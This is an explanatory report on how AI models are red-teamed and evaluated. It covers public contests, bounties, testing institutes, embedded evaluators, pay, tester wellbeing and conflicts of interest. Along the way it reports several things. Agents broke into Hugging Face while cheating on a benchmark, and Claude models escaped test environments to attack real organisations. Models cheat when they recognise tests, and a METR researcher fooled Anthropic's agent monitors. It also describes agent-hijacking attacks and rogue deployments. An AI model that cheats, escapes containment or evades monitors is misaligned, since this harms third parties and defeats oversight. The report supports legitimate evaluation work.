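Bringing in more people does not guarantee that they will test for a wider range of problems. At DEF CON, the task about different languages attracted 414 of the 17,469 conversations, or 2.4%, while the one about a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350. The least popular task, with 191, asked entrants to show that a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. Participants chose their own tasks, and many picked ones that were fun or quick to understand. Organisers who want varied findings may have to recruit people for particular tasks or offer more points for neglected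 ones.

The complaint that open events produce shallow findings also fits DEF CON fairly well. Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, including the model's replies, so entrants typically wrote about five prompts in each. Five prompts are enough to catch a false statement but rarely enough to find out how often it occurs or what causes it. CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and shown that building a red-teaming industry would not be easy.

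The bounties have almost the opposite problem. A jailbreak that works across all the set questions is a serious finding and may take weeks to discover. But OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen the questions in advance, and both sets are about biology. These programmes would not reward a participant for finding that the model gives dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager, although another reporting channel may accept the finding. Applicants also have to state their experience or go through a selection process, which probably excludes many of the people DEF CON was meant to include.

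Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* objects to this choice of subjects in another OpenAI contest. It argues that hypothetical worst cases should not consistently overshadow harms that are already happening, and it asks OpenAI to explain how it acts on the findings. The objection is partly about priorities, and a developer can reasonably pay most for attacks that might help to kill large numbers of people. The request for an explanation is harder to dismiss, because a developer could publish how many findings it received and fixed without revealing the attacks.

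Even a generous public contest usually begins after the company has made the most important decisions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* points out that the public gets to examine systems companies have already built but has no direct part in shaping those still in development. A contestant can show that an agent is easy to hijack but had no say in whether the company gave it access to people's email. The norm-setting workshops consider such questions earlier, but they draw mostly on researchers, officials and company staff, and very few contest entrants are likely to attend.

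## Testing firms and institutes as partners

A contest entrant or a member of OpenAI's network deals with the developer as an individual, but much of the testing that developers now cite comes from employees of an organisation, which signs the contract and receives access on their behalf. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025, it listed nine outside testers of GPT-5, all of them organisations. One was Gray Swan's contest platform, through which some individuals still took part.

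### Why the work moved to organisations

METR, another of the nine, started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 separately from the red team. It became a separate non-profit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its best-known test estimates how long a task a model can finish alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Such a test requires programmers, many tasks and a lot of computing power, which an expert on an hourly fee doesn't have. OpenAI treats such work as a distinct kind of outside testing, in which a team uses its own methods to arrive at a claim about a particular capability.

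Official commitments also favour organisations over individuals. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless they have shown a model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after a reasonable effort. The evaluators must follow strict security protocols, which would be hard for someone working alone on a home computer. In September 2026 six American technology companies promised at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

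Testers at a firm or institute deal with the developer through their employer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed inside the organisation, for information about unreleased models, relations with developers, policy work and funding. Two METR researchers may therefore be unable to discuss a model with each other. METR negotiates with the developer for the right to publish findings, and a researcher who resigns would normally lose their access.

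In return, the tester gets support that individuals rarely have. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating its agreements for a risk assessment of four developers. Few volunteers would have a lawyer to read such an agreement or ask for changes to it. An organisation can also complain about poor access without exposing any one employee, though the developer may hold the complaint against the organisation.

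### Three kinds of partner

Developers work with paid firms, non-profits and government institutes. Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it tested GPT-5, is a paid firm. The government institutes are CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain.

| | Irregular | METR | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Donors; METR takes no fee for risk assessments but accepts free use of models | Taxpayers |
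| Access | Early versions of GPT-5 and the version proposed for release | The same for GPT-5; in 2026 also internal models and unpublished company information | Early access; UK AISI also had versions with some safeguards removed |
| Time | Three weeks at most for GPT-5 | Three weeks at most for GPT-5; longer for some later work | A continuing partnership, including weekly meetings between OpenAI and UK AISI |
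| Publication | OpenAI must approve results from before release | The same for GPT-5; Anthropic gave up its right of approval in October 2026 | After review by the company |
| Redaction | OpenAI may remove confidential information | The same at OpenAI; only listed categories at Anthropic | The company may ask for redactions |

The 2025 entries come mainly from the Future of Life Institute, which relied on the companies' documents and survey answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the longest and deepest access that any tester received, so most testers may have had less of both. The deepest access was to a helpful-only model with no filters. None of the companies reported letting outsiders examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, although the European code gives this as an example of adequate access.

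In the GPT-5 testing, Irregular assessed how well the model could evade defences, attack a simulated network, and find and exploit vulnerabilities. Paid testers can have considerable freedom in such work but little say over the conclusions. Google DeepMind paid outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them choose their methods, but didn't name them. The testers handed over their raw data and analyses, and the company's own experts rated how serious the harms were and wrote the reports.

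METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, but it does accept access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. It therefore still depends on developers' consent. METR has more freedom with models that anyone can use, and it lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement".

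Government institutes also depend on developers' consent. The American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records. Such voluntary agreements can give an institute extensive access. For its work on biological misuse, UK AISI received prototypes of safeguards and internal policy documents, and could read the reasoning of the models OpenAI used as monitors. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI responded with engineering changes, stricter enforcement of its policies and some retraining of models.

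CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, is the most detailed example of what such a partnership can find. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. Its team then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the team's mix of skills, since the attack needed both conventional hacking and knowledge of how AI agents fail. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account of a success, though it does disclose a serious flaw in the company's product.

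Other developers' arrangements varied widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave early snapshots to UK AISI and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming. Anthropic tried to reproduce their initial findings, and they could publish after it had reviewed the text. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities, but by November it had reported that unnamed testers had used a helpful-only model for more than five weeks. It may have hired them in the meantime, or its July answer may have been about a different model. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

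### Complaints about time, cost and access

Some evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that by the summer of 2026 they were getting days with a model before its release, where they had once had weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer also capped how much they could use it, so they could not finish a large evaluation before the release. At the same time, models had become capable enough to need longer tests, which use more computing power.

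The article doesn't say which developers had cut the time. In 2025 the longest any outside tester got was between two and three weeks at OpenAI and between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind, so a few days would be a steep drop at either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that protests about a short deadline risks being denied access next time.

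Good tests are also becoming expensive to write. A developer asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy details of those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

More time and money would not solve everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it was run. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks this gets harder as testers move from a single model to groups of agents working together, because more can vary. Chan adds that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested.

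Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should come in earlier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, long before the public gets it. He might worry about cases like GPT-5 in 2025, which outsiders finished testing only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company. They could still warn OpenAI about what customers might do with the model, but employees were already using it.

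### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026, attempts to examine this earlier stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also gave METR unpublished information about their staff's use of AI agents, their monitoring of those agents, and incidents in which agents had misbehaved. The assessment covered February and March.

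METR asked whether agents inside these companies could cause serious harm, whether they would try, and whether anyone would stop them. Its main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

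Some of the evidence had to be gathered on site. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real agent would have had to plan the attack in writing. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks current models would find the same attack very hard.

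METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This arrangement gave METR far more evidence than a pre-release test would have, but readers who doubt a conclusion may not be able to see what supports it. In an update for its supporters, who fund the work, METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

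Anthropic used a similar arrangement when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on itself. METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

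In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists a second exercise from August to October 2026 and proposes that developers let it study their internal incidents, of which there were several by then.

### When tests reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

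On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

A test of this kind involves several parties, and each can assume that another has checked that the test environment is isolated. The developer supplies the model, sometimes with its safeguards off. Its staff or an outside firm builds the environment and must make sure the model cannot get out. An organisation that the model attacks outside the environment has not agreed to the test, and may be the first to notice the attack. A contract for outside testing therefore needs to settle who checks the internet connection, who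 monitors the test and who warns the victim.

The usual privacy terms make outside tests harder to monitor. Several developers told the Future of Life Institute that they don't keep evaluators' prompts or the models' answers, and the European code forbids signatories to store or analyse them without permission. Evaluators want this protection because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them. But a developer that keeps no record of a test may be unable to tell if it goes wrong, which leaves the evaluator to catch the problem.

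An evaluator also cannot count on the developer to be the more cautious of the two. When Canal of EquiStamp worried about the price of unpublished vulnerabilities, one frontier developer suggested that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" and discover new ones by itself. EquiStamp would then have been supervising an agent that was searching real companies' software for vulnerabilities.

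OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI removed non-public information from the researchers' report, and the researchers revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. They say they took out nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

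They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators rarely admit this. Readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry, but the admission supports Chan's view that evaluators have to keep developers happy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

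In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its internal models and information. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators then published a letter listing their minimum conditions, which included control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

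The same month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic was to pay for the work directly, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

The companies were less generous in private than their chief executives had been in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

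Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve the whole text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

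On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

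These terms are much better than most evaluators get. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR was the only one in the top tier when it joined, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may publish without approval. In the bottom tier, organisations such as SecureBio do narrower reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish, as under the 2025 rule.

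Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and leave some unread. Unlike bank inspectors, who have a regulator's backing, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

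OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded evaluators will have a harder job, because they need employees to tell them where to look.

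On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

Apollo's terms are the most fully public. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed from their two reports, but it can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can restrict access for security,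 engineering or intellectual property reasons. The start date was still unknown when The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported the agreement.

The other assignments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

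In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, may speak only to certain people, and will be there for weeks or months. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks, with wider access, in early 2027.

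All three dismissed employees also saw the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside evaluators were still bargaining for small improvements in what they could see. Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Balesni had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and says nobody had a good answer.

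## Red teaming as a career

The six METR employees at Anthropic test AI for a living, but many outside testers do not. A member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network who worked only ten hours in a year at about $100 an hour, the usual rate for GPT-4 testers, would earn about $1,000. People who want to earn more have to combine testing with another job, take contract work, compete for prizes, join an evaluator or a developer, or start a company.

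### Routes into the work

Torin van den Bulk has a day job at the security consultancy ControlPlane and has tested four OpenAI products as an outsider: GPT-4o, the small model o3-mini, Operator (an agent that uses websites) and Deep Research (an assistant that browses the web and runs code). ControlPlane describes this work in a case study, *OpenAI: Red Teaming GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini, and Deep Research*. The testers tried giving GPT-4o malicious instructions through speech. They also tried to hijack Operator using fake emails and websites in a simulated desktop. For o3-mini, they compared unlabelled versions of several models side by side.

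ControlPlane doesn't say which findings were van den Bulk's or what OpenAI paid. It takes most of the results from OpenAI's system cards, which describe the work of whole groups. ControlPlane ends the case study by inviting readers to ask about its AI security services. For a consultancy, advertising such work may be worth more than the fee.

Contract workers get much less recognition. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a journalist who covers AI describes past jobs rating AI for several third-party companies. The tasks included scoring a model's answers, writing prompts to see whether it could handle unclear instructions, and sometimes trying to make it break its own rules on offensive content. The journalist never learned whose model it was and found the time limits too short for careful work. Someone who wanted a career in red teaming would have had no client to name and no findings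 to describe from these jobs.

Valen Tagliabue built his reputation partly through jailbreaking contests. He studied psychology and cognitive science, and he specialises in putting emotional pressure on models, for example through flattery or threats. According to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek retelling of a *Guardian* article, he has done well in these contests, worked with AI developers, and reports the flaws he finds to the companies concerned. He says money is not his main motive. Other successful contestants, such as the lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's first contest, also have another profession.

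Founders have to find customers as well as look for flaws. Paul Röttger already had a company, Rewire, when OpenAI asked him to test GPT-4. A founder may also have to spend a lot before earning anything, for example on unpublished flaws like those EquiStamp needed for its benchmark.

### Pay

Salaries for in-house red-teamers are far higher than what an occasional tester is likely to earn. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) and a job-board copy of its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* give examples of in-house salaries. IBTimes Singapore's *US Startup is Paying $800 a Day to Hire a Human* gives a less reliable figure for short engagements. The publisher used AI to help research the article. The start-up, Memvid, wanted someone to show that chatbots forget things, a problem it claims its own product solves.

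| Work | Form of pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, 2022 | Hourly | About $100 |
| Testing chatbots for Memvid, 2026 | Fee for one day | $800 |
| Red-team engineer, Anthropic Safeguards | Annual salary | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Research engineer, Anthropic Frontier Red Team | Annual salary | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Reward for each new universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 |
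| OpenAI's biology bounty | Reward | Up to $50,000 |
| DEF CON challenge, 2023 | Prize for each of the top three | A graphics card worth $4,500 |

In March 2026, Anthropic advertised the Safeguards job at $300,000 to $320,000. The higher range in July may mean that good candidates had become harder to attract, or that Anthropic was willing to hire more senior people. Both ranges are for experienced specialists at one very well-funded company, and Exame's *O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026) warns readers not to treat the Safeguards range as average pay for red-teamers.

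A bounty hunter would need ten maximum rewards from Anthropic in one year to reach the bottom of that range. Most contestants win nothing. At DEF CON in 2023, the three graphics cards given as prizes were worth $13,500 in total, or about $6 per participant, and 2,241 of the 2,244 participants did not win one. In OpenAI's first biology bounty, only the first person to succeed could win the top reward, while Anthropic's bounty can pay several people.

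### Skills and training

Anthropic's Safeguards listing is for a security engineer who also knows how to attack AI models. Applicants need experience in penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission), red teaming or application security. They must also have jailbroken models and tested agents for prompt injection. Anthropic expects them to know the standard tools for attacking web applications, to build their own automated tests, and to have found new ways of combining small flaws into a serious attack. They also have to explain technical findings to people in other fields. The minimum educational requirement is a bachelor's degree or equivalent training or experience.

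The preferred skills are broader and include machine-learning security, fraud prevention, and getting around systems that detect abuse. The job covers payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts as well as dangerous answers, so experience stopping online scams could be more useful than a background in AI research.

According to Anthropic, its Frontier Red Team is a small research team in its policy organisation, and in 2026 the team is studying highly autonomous AI systems that can improve themselves.

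The Safeguards listing also requires a public body of work, such as blog posts, published bug-bounty reports or entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. This is awkward for outside testers, because NDAs usually stop them from publishing their best findings. Anthropic's own bounty has secrecy rules, so participants can't even use a jailbreak they sold to the company as public evidence when they apply for a job there. Anthropic's hiring staff could presumably check the company's records, but other employers could not.

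Several programmes help outsiders to enter AI safety research, though most of them train researchers in general rather than red-teamers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that are free, cover costs or pay participants:

- ARENA is a bootcamp in London of four to five weeks for engineers. It covers travel, accommodation and meals. Applicants need to know Python and some basic mathematics, and anyone can study its curriculum online.
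- MATS pairs participants with mentors from major developers for 12 weeks and pays $1,250 a week, or $15,000 in total. It often leads to jobs at those developers.
- The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and does not require experience in AI safety.
- M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

Programme places are hard to get. According to a May 2026 guide cited by cleverhack, selective full-time programmes accept about 3% to 10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones accept close to 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted around 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or about 30 people. Most programmes open briefly once or twice a year, so a candidate who misses the deadline may have to wait months.

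These programmes suit engineers better than lawyers or novelists who are good at tricking chatbots. Those people might do better to start with Gray Swan's beginner challenges and certificates, although winning a contest won't teach them web security.

### Psychological harm

Red-teamers have to read disturbing material and also get a model to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that eliciting such material makes red-teaming different from content moderation, in which people review what others have posted. A red-teamer may have to speak like a white supremacist until the model produces similar language, record the output, and start again.

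Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect red-teamers much from distress. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. They still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the character communicated only by text. LiFO reports that Tagliabue was euphoric after manipulating a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules and found himself crying the next day.

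There is little systematic evidence about AI red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) described the empirical research as scarce and drew on studies of content moderators for guidance. *AURA* (2024), by Zhang, Amores and colleagues, is one of the few studies to include red-teamers. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming.

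One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how the bloggers used language, and report back to their team. Some workers suffered moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their moral beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red teaming, the worse they could feel about making the model produce harmful output.

Survey respondents reported milder effects than the interviewees did. On average, they described their sleep as between fair and good and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those who spent more hours on harmful content tended to sleep worse. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Most respondents were full-time employees, so the survey is a poor guide to how freelancers cope.

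Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of red teaming more directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose students and graduates face a strong stereotype of inferiority. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that stereotype, and completed psychological questionnaires before and after.

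Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply. They became more conscious of the stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. Five had reactions, such as a pounding heart or shame, that led the researchers to recommend further support. But 14 wanted more time for the task, and participants gained a sense of agency from protecting others. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group. They repeated the questionnaires straight after the task, so they measured short-term upset rather than lasting harm. They also excluded seven applicants with symptoms linked to trauma, whom an ordinary employer might have hired.

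Not every study finds distress. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

Studies of content moderators have larger samples. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. They found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often. This was a single survey, so it can't prove that the content caused the symptoms. Half of those who had moved from customer support to moderation said the change improved their wellbeing.

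Pendse and colleagues attribute a much higher figure, 93.1% with moderate to severe distress, to an earlier survey by Spence and others. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% for the earlier work they set out to replicate, so the 93.1% figure is probably a mistake or a different measure.

### What employers offer

All nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five used it. One interviewee found therapy at work useless because the sessions excluded problems outside work. Another valued group therapy because they learned that colleagues had similar experiences. Some red-teamers could use a prepared list of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have come up with the abuse themselves.

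Companies can also blur disturbing images or show them in black and white. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, name Facebook among the companies that have tried to protect moderators. But blurring is little help to red-teamers who have to read and write offensive text, and eight of the nine people in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with text.

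The benefits of support services are uncertain. The moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used them had less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality scored worse on every measure. An employer could address that worry by denying managers access to counselling records.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found much less support when they interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological help, and one worker said staff had to look after their own mental health. Junior people often did the testing, and one team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, after men complained about the effects of testing for AI-generated pornography or left, managers gradually gave all of it to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to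 quit. This account comes from one of only two women in the study, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

Contract workers may get no mental health support even where employees do. Pendse and colleagues note that many red-teamers are not full-time employees and may lack benefits that would make mental healthcare affordable.

### Better models and the market for generalists

Automated attackers now do much of the routine probing at OpenAI and Anthropic. This could make red teaming cheaper and less unpleasant, and Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to reduce the time people spend reading harmful content. But it also removes the kind of task a beginner could do.

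Easy findings have become rare in the best models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked models for help with cyber misuse. The two best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, broke the rules on fewer than 1% of the prompts, or 18 at most. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, did so on 44%, or more than 800. A generalist who tries familiar bad requests would therefore find many failures in some models but almost none in others.

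Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, then asking cybersecurity experts whether what it built is dangerous. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which a tester can spot only by knowing what people who defend computer networks ordinarily ask for. Scale AI, which published the article on its website, sells red teaming and benefits if customers think they need experts. Still, the advice fits Anthropic's listing, which asks for security experience and includes building automated tests in the job.

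Some companies still want generalists. In *AI Red Teamer*, an undated advertisement, July AI seeks writers, storytellers and creative thinkers. The SlashGear writer reported that all the rating companies in question were still recruiting. Exame describes red-teaming jobs that focus on content and unexpected behaviour alongside the engineering jobs. These sources show demand, but not whether it is growing or how well the jobs pay.

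Red-teamers have also been reluctant to automate their work. Eleven of those Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the existing ones, which they found inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. One used ChatGPT to rewrite false news stories for a test, so that a small team could produce many versions. These interviews predate the automated attackers that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, so some of the complaints may no longer apply.

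Generalists will probably still find work, but steady, well-paid jobs are more likely to go to people who can build automated tests or judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Someone who speaks a language that developers test poorly, such as Khmer, can still find serious faults without technical training, and new products will keep creating openings for imaginative people. But once somebody has found an attack, a developer can automate many variations of it, so a generalist may get only a few days' work from a discovery that once would have kept a team busy for weeks.

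## When the tester is also a customer or supplier

Occasional red teaming rarely pays enough to live on, and many outside testers have other dealings with the developers whose models they test. Some build products on the models. Others sell services to the developer, own its shares, accept its grants or hope to work there. Each tie creates a conflict of interest because the tester stands to gain or lose something that could influence their judgement.

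A conflict of interest makes biased judgement more likely but doesn't prove it. A customer may write a harsh report about a model their business depends on, and a tester with no ties may be careless or easily impressed. A tester can also be biased without lying. The hope of another contract could slightly influence which risks they spend time on, how long they persist after a refusal, and whether they rate a finding as medium or high, all without their noticing. Readers can't check most of these decisions, because reports rarely list the attacks a tester didn't try.

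### Five ties and their likely effects

A customer with early access to a model can start building on it before competitors do. Waymark was in this position when Labenz tested GPT-4. A customer who writes a damaging report might lose the next preview or the attention of the developer's engineers, or delay a model they are waiting to use. This gives them some reason to understate safety problems, though they have good reason to report ordinary product faults frankly because they want the developer to fix them. The distortion may be greatest in what they report about refusals. A business that wants a more compliant model may report every needless refusal and overlook answers that the model should have refused.

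Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI have acknowledged part of this problem. They use the phrase "picking early winners" for the unfair advantage that early access may give testers, and write that the issue needs addressing but don't propose how. They are concerned with fairness and the integrity of the process, but the advantage can also affect the findings, since a tester who profits from early access has a reason not to upset the company that grants it.

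A supplier, such as a testing firm, wants another contract. Developers usually want to hear about flaws in private, while they can still fix them, so a firm that finds nothing has little to sell. The firm may exaggerate in a private report, because a long list of serious flaws justifies more work. But developers usually prefer good news in a public report, so the firm has a reason to soften its wording there, and the public may read a milder account than the developer did.

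A tester who owns shares in the developer loses money if bad news lowers the company's value, so they might write a more reassuring report, especially just before a funding round or stock-market listing. A tester who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive. Former employees are the testers most likely to own shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for a certain period.

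A grantee receives research money or free use of the developer's models, and a critical report could put the next grant at risk. That risk may affect what grantees study more than what they conclude. A researcher who relies on a developer's free credits might study a problem the company already admits and avoid one it disputes. Grants from donors who worry about catastrophic risks could have the opposite effect, since alarming results help show that the work is needed.

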